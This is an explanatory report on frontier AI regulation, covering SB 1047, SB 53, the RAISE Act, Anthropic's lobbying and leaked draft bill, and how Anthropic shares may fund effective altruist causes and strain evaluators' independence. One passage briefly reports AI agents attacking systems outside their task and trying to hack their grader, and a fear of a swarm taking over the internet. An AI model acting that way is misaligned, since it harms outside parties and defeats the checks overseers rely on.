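Proposals for governing frontier AI differ mainly in how much they leave to the companies.

| Position | What it involves | Prominent backers |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Companies write their own safety policies, such as RSPs, and may change them | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Disclosure laws | Companies must publish their policies and report serious incidents | Anthropic from 2025 |
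| Liability and mandatory testing | Courts can punish careless developers, or officials can stop models that fail tests | Center for AI Safety; Anthropic from June 2026 |
| Coordinated slowdown | All frontier developers advance more slowly, with government help | Amodei from September 2026 |
| Halt | Governments forbid the training of more capable models, ideally by treaty | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), PauseAI |

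In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful models. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed a California bill that did not require them. It argued, as Google often has, that the federal government should set the rules rather than the states. Altman and Demis Hassabis both called for slower development in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies, but neither has said as much as Amodei about what a law should contain.

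Effective altruists disagree about how far governments should go in regulating AI. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research institute RAND, wrote that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from that year, describes him as a well-known effective altruist. In June 2023 Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that also has ties to effective altruism, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

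That September, the movement's online forum held a debate about pausing AI. Holly Elmore, who had worked at the EA research group Rethink Priorities and later ran PauseAI's American branch, argued for a pause. The AI researcher Nora Belrose replied that a pause would probably backfire. Belrose argued that safety researchers would have no new models to learn from, and that faster chips would accumulate during the pause, causing a sudden jump in progress when it ended. Three years later, MIRI advocates an international halt, while other people with EA ties work at the companies that would have to stop.

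### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047 turned these differences into an open fight. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, probably more than any model then on sale. In its final form, a developer had to:

- write, publish and follow a plan for preventing critical harms, meaning mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million;
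- take reasonable care that its model did not cause such harms;
- be able to shut down any copy of the model it controlled;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours;
- leave whistleblowers unpunished.

The shutdown rule attracted the most attention. Telecomlive's *Anthropic says California AI bill’s benefits likely outweigh costs* called it "effectively a kill switch".

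Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's non-profit, was linked to effective altruism through the $5.2 million that the non-profit had received from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. Encode Justice, a youth group, began by campaigning against the use of an algorithm in bail decisions. Economic Security Project Action worked on cash payments to poor families and on monopolies. People close to effective altruism therefore played an important part in the bill, but two of its three sponsors had come to AI from other causes. The actors' union and Elon Musk also supported it.

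*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called Wiener's bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that no company would need a state agency's permission to train a model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also sent him letters of concern, and that OpenAI complained of an uncertain legal environment.

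### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic took a position between the two camps in July 2024, offering to support the bill if the legislature amended it. It wanted to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Under the draft, California could sue a company for an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted the state to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. A court would then treat a poor plan as evidence of carelessness.

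The company argued that nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. Its own RSP was less than a year old, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities. The company said a state agency with no experience building such models might easily demand the wrong precautions.

Critics replied that the law punishes reckless drivers before they hit anyone. Liability also deters poorly when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a hypothetical developer worth $20 billion risks causing $500 billion of harm. A court can take no more than the $20 billion, so a purely selfish owner would count only 4% of the damage when deciding how careful to be. Anthropic's argument about ignorance was fair in 2024, but a company that expected AI to endanger millions of people had unusually good reasons to want enforcement before the harm.

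Anthropic got most of what it wanted. By one critic's count, the legislature fully met five of its nine requests, partly met three and refused one. The draft bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to write guidance and review companies' compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called a version that included the division "a strong framework for effective oversight". The August amendments removed the division and sharply limited lawsuits before any harm occurred. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) notes that some of the division's powers moved to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors.

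On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Anthropic (2024) now credited the bill with giving companies "real incentives" to foresee the risks of their models, though it still disliked the remaining powers over auditing.

Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 was not a formal endorsement. Letters to a Californian governor normally state a position in the subject line, as the company's July letter had, but this one did not. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, had also called one of Anthropic's requests a cynical procedural move, because it would have given more committees a chance to kill the bill. Still, Anthropic was one of very few frontier developers to say anything favourable about the bill, which made it harder for the others to argue that no serious AI company could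 accept it. Anthropic's net effect is uncertain, because it helped to weaken the bill and nobody knows whether the stronger version would have passed.

### The employees and the veto

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that spring, and his former colleague William Saunders publicly criticised the company's opposition to the bill. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, then opposed it once it was proposed. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. Those still working at OpenAI, Google and Meta were publicly disagreeing with their employers, which opposed it.

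Some prominent opponents were Democrats with no obvious stake in the industry. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to the Assembly's speaker acknowledging the amendments but citing "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. The industry had made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill would burden small companies. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later became a trustee and then an executive of Anthropic.

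### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the experts' recommendation to put disclosure first. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Newsom signed the final version in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

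| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models costing over $100m | Mainly frontier developers with over $500m in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500m in yearly revenue |
| Must publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
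| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine, first violation | 10% of the computing cost of training | $1m | $1m |

SB 1047's maximum fine would have increased with the amount spent on training compute, and would have been $10 million for a model with $100 million of compute. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, even for a company that spends $10 billion on training. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 depend mainly on journalists, investors and customers reacting to what companies publish.

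Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked the state to accept compliance with European or federal standards instead. During the debate, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer. OpenAI, which was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, said it suspected him of backing some of its critics. Calvin said the company had also demanded his private messages about SB 53. A senior OpenAI employee publicly criticised the tactic.

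Anthropic was at first less supportive of the New York bill. Clark warned in June 2025 that fines of several million dollars for technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". He was wrong about smaller companies, because the bill then covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power. Anthropic later supported the Act, and in 2026 it also backed SB 315 in Illinois, which will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Such audits were one of the main duties lost when SB 1047 failed.

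### Money in elections

American charities may not support candidates, so EA-linked non-profits can't buy election advertisements. Companies and rich individuals can, through political action committees.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and others launched the political group Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes state AI laws and wants a single, lighter federal standard. By the end of the year it reported raising $125 million. Meta had set aside about $65 million for its own committees by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former congressmen that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On these early figures, the two industry efforts had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic had given.

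Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Many OpenAI employees disagreed with their bosses, as Kokotajlo's colleagues had over SB 1047. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Anthropic's employees mostly donated in line with their chief executive.

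### The proposals to slow down

Until 2026 Anthropic asked for little regulation beyond disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had known roughly what to fear from AI but not how to test for it, so early laws might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thought the dangers had arrived, and he wanted AI rules modelled on those for aircraft, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might speed up the other three.

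On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. One such tool might let a country check how much computing power another was using to train a model. The letter did not ask anyone to stop work immediately, which helps explain why so many current lab employees signed it.

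Amodei took up the phrase in September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on progress and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The second step needs the government's help because competing companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

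In November he set out five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government can block its release, its internal use or its training.
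3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law also moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fourth principle, Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. These delays set the company back, and a rival that doesn't adopt them gains the same amount of time, so one company can't go much further alone.

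Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", for much the same reasons he gives for building AI at all. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that good engineering solves most of the problems of today's systems, but he wants Amodei to go further. He calls even the standard to which Anthropic wants to raise its rivals "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. They therefore disagree mainly about whether care and a moderate delay can make such a system safe. If they can, a halt would delay medical progress by years and perhaps give China the lead, but if nobody yet knows how to make it safe, a 90-day wait only postpones the same risk. Supporters of a halt can point to Anthropic's inconclusive tests for biological risks,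 since a slowdown works only if somebody can tell when it is safe to go on. But they still have to explain how governments would verify a halt and persuade every capable country to join.

### Do EA groups and Anthropic want to shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. He used the phrase again about Amodei's November 2026 proposals. According to eNCA, he also claims that organisations tied to EA are part of the same campaign.

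Curi and Caputo, who obtained the White House memo, report that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser accused the movement of building an "AI-doom pipeline" and of putting foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families". In the passages they quote, the adviser attacks effective altruists' values and Amodei's connections to them, but makes no claim about shutting out competitors. Calling Amodei one of the network's builders is an exaggeration, because he advised GiveWell and Open Philanthropy but founded neither.

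A 2023 Politico investigation found that Open Philanthropy money had paid for technology fellows in the offices of three senators leading work on AI legislation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that people from Open Philanthropy's network would promote licensing, which only a few companies could afford. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had close ties to Open Philanthropy and to Dustin Moskovitz, who had bought Anthropic shares.

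Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that rules for frontier models would burden the companies with the most resources and leave smaller ones alone. The director of the Horizon Institute, which placed the fellows, said it did not select them for their beliefs about AI or pursue particular policies. The fellowships gave people chosen by an EA-funded group unusual access to lawmakers. But Congress has passed no licensing law in the three years since, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network had taken over Washington.

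Whether Levine or Raji is right depends on the rule.

| Rule | Does it bind Anthropic? | Who probably gains commercially |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Companies with less than $500m in revenue, which escape most or all of the duties |
| Mandatory testing above a computing threshold | Yes | Large developers, which can spread the cost |
| An industry-wide speed limit | Yes | Whichever company is ahead when it starts |
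| Limits on selling chips to China | Hardly | American AI developers, at the expense of Chinese ones and of chip makers |

SB 53 is the worst example for Sacks's argument that Anthropic uses regulation to crush small competitors. Amodei (2025) answered the charge a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, noting that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for companies with under $500 million in revenue. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Lawfare also notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies. A firm with the aim Sacks describes would be very unlikely to propose exempting small competitors, or to spend the summer of 2024 trying to weaken SB 1047, as Anthropic did.

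Mandatory testing fits the charge better because it would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would have paid about 0.3% of its revenue, which was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. A challenger with $500 million in revenue would pay 4%, about fourteen times as large a share. Clark opposed licensing in 2023, when Anthropic was a small company, and Amodei proposed something close to it once Anthropic was one of the largest. The evidence of danger also grew in those three years, so the timing is consistent with both commercial motives and sincere concern.

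The proposed speed limit would benefit Anthropic most, since it was leading the race when Amodei suggested it, and the law could keep rivals from catching up. However, Altman and Hassabis also called for a slowdown, and they had good reason to object if they thought it would only preserve Anthropic's lead. Limits on chip exports have the most obvious commercial benefit, though Anthropic has also given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control.

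The record doesn't support the claim that Anthropic or EA groups have mainly tried to keep start-ups out. Anthropic does tend to favour rules it can easily follow. SB 53, for example, required it to publish a safety policy it had already been publishing for two years. Favouring such rules is self-interested, but if the policy is good, the public also benefits when competitors have to match it.

### Does Anthropic weaken the rules?

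Safety advocates found better evidence for their own charge on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. Labs could pay the evaluators who checked them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

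Congress already had a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, identifies two main differences between that bill and Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and it made it much harder to block a dangerous model. A judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

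Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, but Anthropic's would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would give the Commerce Department no power to tighten the standards later, so only Congress could respond if the risks grew. This was an odd choice for a company whose chief executive had complained in June that Congress moves far too slowly for AI. Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI systems that escape containment.

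Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned Anthropic's published ideas into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, released in June, did say that any override of state law "should be surgical". Cimino admitted that the draft's wording on this point was "not precise enough" and promised to change it. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that officials might abuse a power to halt models.

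The fear of abuse had some basis, since the administration had already fallen out badly with Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes that possibility seriously but thinks the government must be able to stop a dangerous model before arguing about it, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. A law could meet both concerns by letting officials block a model for a few days while a judge reviews the order. Anthropic's draft instead put nearly all the burden of delay on the government.

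The leaked bill is consistent with Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 and RAISE. Each time, the company supported regulation in general but objected to enforcement. One critic also claims that it lobbied hard against a part of SB 1047 that would have made cloud companies check who was buying large amounts of computing power, a rule that mattered far more to Amazon, its investor, than to Anthropic. But the company has moved towards its critics' position after each dispute, and in 2024 and 2025 it accepted more regulation than OpenAI, Google or Meta did.

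In his November essay, Amodei answered several of the objections. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. He also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases, which went well beyond the leaked draft of six weeks earlier. The backlash probably hastened the change, though Cimino had already said that some of the newer ideas were not ready for legal drafting.

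Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto it. If Anthropic wants to shape the legislation, it will have to show lawmakers a revised bill well before January, and the bill's wording will be better evidence of what the company wants than an essay.

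## AI company shares as a source of money for effective altruist causes

Until 2022, money mostly flowed from effective altruists to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried helped fund Anthropic's first two years. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, effective altruists have expected far larger sums to flow the other way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that earlier pledges and a new company fund would together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. At the offer price of $83 a share, that is about $280 billion. Very little of it has reached a charity, and nobody has promised that effective altruist causes will get most of it.

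### Pledges by founders and employees

All seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. They seem to have first mentioned this in a December 2024 video, and it became widely known when Fortune (2026) and others reported it in January 2026. The Associated Press values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, which matches the value of 80% of the founders' roughly 1.68 billion shares.

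The value of the founders' pledge depends heavily on the date. In March 2026 Transformer calculated that it was worth $37.8 billion, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. By May a private funding round valued the company at $965 billion, according to SmartAsset, which would make the pledge worth about $72 billion. Each dollar on the share price now adds or removes about $1.3 billion. No public document legally binds the founders to give any of it.

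Early employees could pledge part of their equity when they were hired, usually through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. Donors can't take back what they put in, but they advise on where it goes and can wait years before doing so. Shares already in such an account are therefore more likely to reach charity than shares a founder has only promised to give. It is unclear how many of the pledged shares have moved into these accounts.

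Most employees have had few chances to turn shares into donations. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. According to one informal account, their donor-advised funds sold another $250 million or so and would have sold more without a cap. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

### How the company match works

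Anthropic matches employees' donations with its own shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company offered early hires three shares for every one they donated, and that roughly half of its employees take part in matching. According to Longterm Wiki, the match covers up to half of an employee's equity at three to one for people hired by 2024, and up to a quarter at one to one for people hired from 2025. Early employees apparently kept their original terms when the company changed the offer.

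Suppose two employees each hold $4 million in shares and give as much as the company will match.

| | Hired by 2024 | Hired from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $2m | $1m |
| Anthropic adds | $6m | $1m |
| Charities receive | $8m | $2m |
| Employee keeps | $2m | $3m |

The earlier employee gives twice as much as the later one, but charities receive four times as much as a result. This favours the causes early employees care about, and effective altruists made up a larger part of the staff early on. Early employees' shares have also had longer to grow in value.

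Anthropic pays the match in non-voting Class N stock. According to Anthropic's prospectus, these shares generally become ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity can therefore raise money by selling them but can't use them to influence the company. Other shareholders bear the cost, since each new share slightly dilutes their stakes. In October, Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

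### The company's fund and Moskovitz's stake

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approved. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If the company's value rose by 50% and the board added 2%, the fund's stake would be worth about 2.1 times its starting value (1.5 × 7 ÷ 5, ignoring dilution).

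The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Anthropic says this lets it choose between large donations to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Its main example is helping workers displaced by AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but by late October it had not said who would oversee the fund or receive the money. Anthropic did not tie the fund to EA causes in its announcement.

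Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the non-profit. Moskovitz, who had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, said the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that every frontier company should slow down.

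Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed on X that the stake went to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The growth is plausible because Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, but the couple have not confirmed the figures or the recipient.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Position in late November 2026 |
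|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | ~$112bn | A promise |
| Employees' pledges and the match | perhaps ~$100bn | Partly promised, partly in donor-advised funds |
| Public Benefit Fund, 846.8m shares | ~$70bn | A company plan; Anthropic would keep control |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's stake | billions, undisclosed | Given to an unnamed non-profit |

The employees' figure is inferred from rounded numbers by subtracting 5% for the fund and about 8% for the founders from Anthropic's 20%. The only large sum known to have become cash for charity is the roughly $250 million from February, less than a thousandth of the total on paper.

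OpenAI's shares could also fund a great deal of philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake that Olson values at about $130 billion. The foundation is independent of the EA movement, although Paul Christiano sits on its board.

### How much will reach effective altruist causes?

The best evidence of whether money from Anthropic shares will go to EA causes is how the company's founders and staff have behaved so far. Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell have signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing how to find out which charities do the most good. Ben Mann, whom Transformer counts among the co-founders, published a 2019 post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". These are good signs that some founders will give to EA causes, but they do not show what share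 of their money those causes will receive.

There is less evidence about the wider staff. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival labs combined. They were a tiny part of the workforce, but employees can donate to EA causes without attending conferences. By March, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to four candidates who favour AI regulation, including Alex Bores. Few effective altruists would consider Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, a top priority, but at least one co-founder plans to donate to it, according to the US Treasury Secretary.

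The prospect of this money has already changed what other donors do. When Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, it said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Jeff Kaufman, who works on pandemic detection, had similarly argued in December 2025 that if a charity will soon have plenty of money, a dollar does more good there now than later. Global health groups have therefore benefited from Anthropic's wealth before receiving much of it. They could face a funding gap in a few years if the donations don't come.

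Charities are also preparing for new donations, though this reflects their hopes more than donors' plans. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, but he had spoken to only a couple of Anthropic employees. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of the $15 phones that recipients need.

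Forecasts vary widely. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. That figure covers every cause, and donors may give less than they intend. The same month, users of Manifold's prediction market *how much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?* gave a 29% chance that charities would receive $10 billion or more by the end of 2030, and a 32% chance that they would receive less than $1 billion. Their median was a little over $3 billion. The market had few bettors, and its forecast would probably be higher now because the listing has since made large donations much easier.

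The cautious view has some historical support. Benjamin Soskis, who studies the history of philanthropy, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Rich donors are often busy, and giving away billions well takes staff and time. The shares could also fall. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, cites research on about 26,000 American stocks since 1926, in which 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain. Anthropic may belong to that 4%, but a charity that plans around one company's shares takes an unusual risk.

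As with FTX's collapse, a crash in the value of Anthropic's shares would shrink future gifts, but it would not undo earlier ones. FTX's bankruptcy allowed its creditors to demand money back from charities because the donations came from a fraud, whereas Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately.

Even modest follow-through by the founders would bring EA causes a lot of money. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they give their $112 billion evenly over 20 years and that a quarter goes to EA causes. Those causes would receive $1.4 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving's total of just over $1 billion in 2025. EA causes will probably receive billions of dollars over the next decade, but whether they will receive tens of billions is a guess. AI safety, global health and animal welfare all have supporters among the likely donors, but there is no good evidence of how the donors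 will divide the money.

### What financial independence means

If Anthropic's shareholders become major donors to AI safety, some of the groups that assess Anthropic will depend on its success. A group is financially independent of a company if it could publish the most damaging finding its evidence supports without expecting to lose much income, and without its staff becoming much poorer. A group that takes no money from Anthropic itself may therefore not be independent if its donors or staff own Anthropic shares.

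A simple calculation gives the exposure through any one funder:

exposure = share of the group's budget from the funder × share of the funder's wealth in the company.

Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a funder supplies 40% of a group's budget and holds half of its own wealth in Anthropic shares. Those shares then back 20% of the group's budget. If they lost 60% of their value and the funder cut all its grants in proportion to its loss of wealth, the group would lose 12% of its budget. Most groups could survive that. They would be in more trouble if the funder disliked a report and withdrew the whole 40%.

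Bass makes the broadest version of the charge, against METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews Anthropic's safety claims. He argues that Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of the network around Anthropic and holds most of its portfolio in Anthropic stock, so METR can't harm the company without putting its own funding at risk. He adds that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI, which creates demand for the evaluators and for regulation that suits Anthropic.

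Several steps in this argument are unproven, including where Moskovitz's stake went. Bass could also apply the argument to opposite findings. He could say that METR was protecting the share price if it reassured people about Anthropic's models, or feeding the hype if it raised the alarm. The argument therefore can't show whether a particular finding is biased. There is still an ordinary conflict of interest, because a donor whose fortune depends on Anthropic has a reason to prefer gentle critics.

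### How METR's funding measures up

METR accepts free model use but no money from AI companies, and its rules on donations from their employees have become stricter. Barnes, who leads METR, once wrote that it was open to donations from lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was much stricter in practice. It now "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?*.

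The rule's wording covers a donor-advised fund whose owner works at Anthropic, but it doesn't obviously cover an employee who gives to a pooled fund and lets the fund's managers choose the recipients. METR lists Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds among its supporters, so employees' money could reach METR through them without breaking the rule.

The rule also doesn't cover investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first round. METR doesn't publish how much each donor gives, and neither man's current stake in Anthropic is public, so outsiders can't calculate how much METR's funding depends on Anthropic shares.

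METR can reasonably dispute the claim that it depends on Good Ventures. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on its published list of supporters, although the list is incomplete and Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center when METR's team was part of it. The list includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and METR earns a small income from the European AI Office. These funders' budgets do not obviously depend on Anthropic. Losing any one donor would hurt METR less than it would hurt a group with a single patron.

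METR's conduct is also some evidence of its independence. According to AI Today, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published two versions of its review. One assessed the report as Anthropic first supplied it, and the other took account of expected changes. METR recommended the original version to readers, which a group trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

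Personal ties are harder to remove. METR's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, from about 2024, disclosed that Karnofsky had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei. Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, now works at METR. Her career doesn't give her a stake in Anthropic, but people who share friends and a worldview with a company's staff may overlook the same problems as the staff, even without a financial tie.

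### Other groups and the choice of whom to fund

Other safety groups have looser rules. Transformer found in March that Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on donations from lab employees. But the lack of a policy is weak evidence that a group serves the labs' interests, since MIRI wants governments to halt the work that gives Anthropic's shares most of their value.

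A funder can also influence the field by choosing which groups to fund. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. An effective altruist predicted on the movement's forum that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". If so, groups working on evaluations and alignment research will grow and those campaigning for a halt will not, even if no donor ever tells a group what to write.

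Coefficient Giving may have refused PauseAI for other reasons. In 2023, when Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth far less, effective altruists were already arguing about whether a pause would backfire. Moskovitz now says publicly that Anthropic should slow down. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, has examined these conflicts of interest in detail and disclosed its own. The conflicts may still affect grantmakers, but this evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's shareholders silence criticism.

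### Safeguards

The most effective step would be for non-profits that hold Anthropic shares to sell them as soon as they can and invest the money broadly. A funder with no Anthropic stock has no financial reason to protect the company, and its grantees don't have to worry about the share price. But the funder would miss any further gains from the shares, which have risen enormously so far.

Evaluators could publish the size of each large gift and ask major donors to disclose their holdings in AI companies. They could also extend their bans to investors and to pooled funds that take lab employees' money. Earmarking would not be enough, because if Longview sent an employee's donation to other projects and used the money this freed for METR, METR would end up with the same amount. Donors could pay several years' funding in advance, so that they couldn't punish an unwelcome report by withholding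 the next grant.

Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Transformer notes that Karnofsky has acknowledged the difficulty, since Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review it. The company could broaden its definition of financial interest to include a reviewer's main donors. If it applied that definition strictly, it would have fewer experienced reviewers to choose from, because EA-linked money helped build much of the field.

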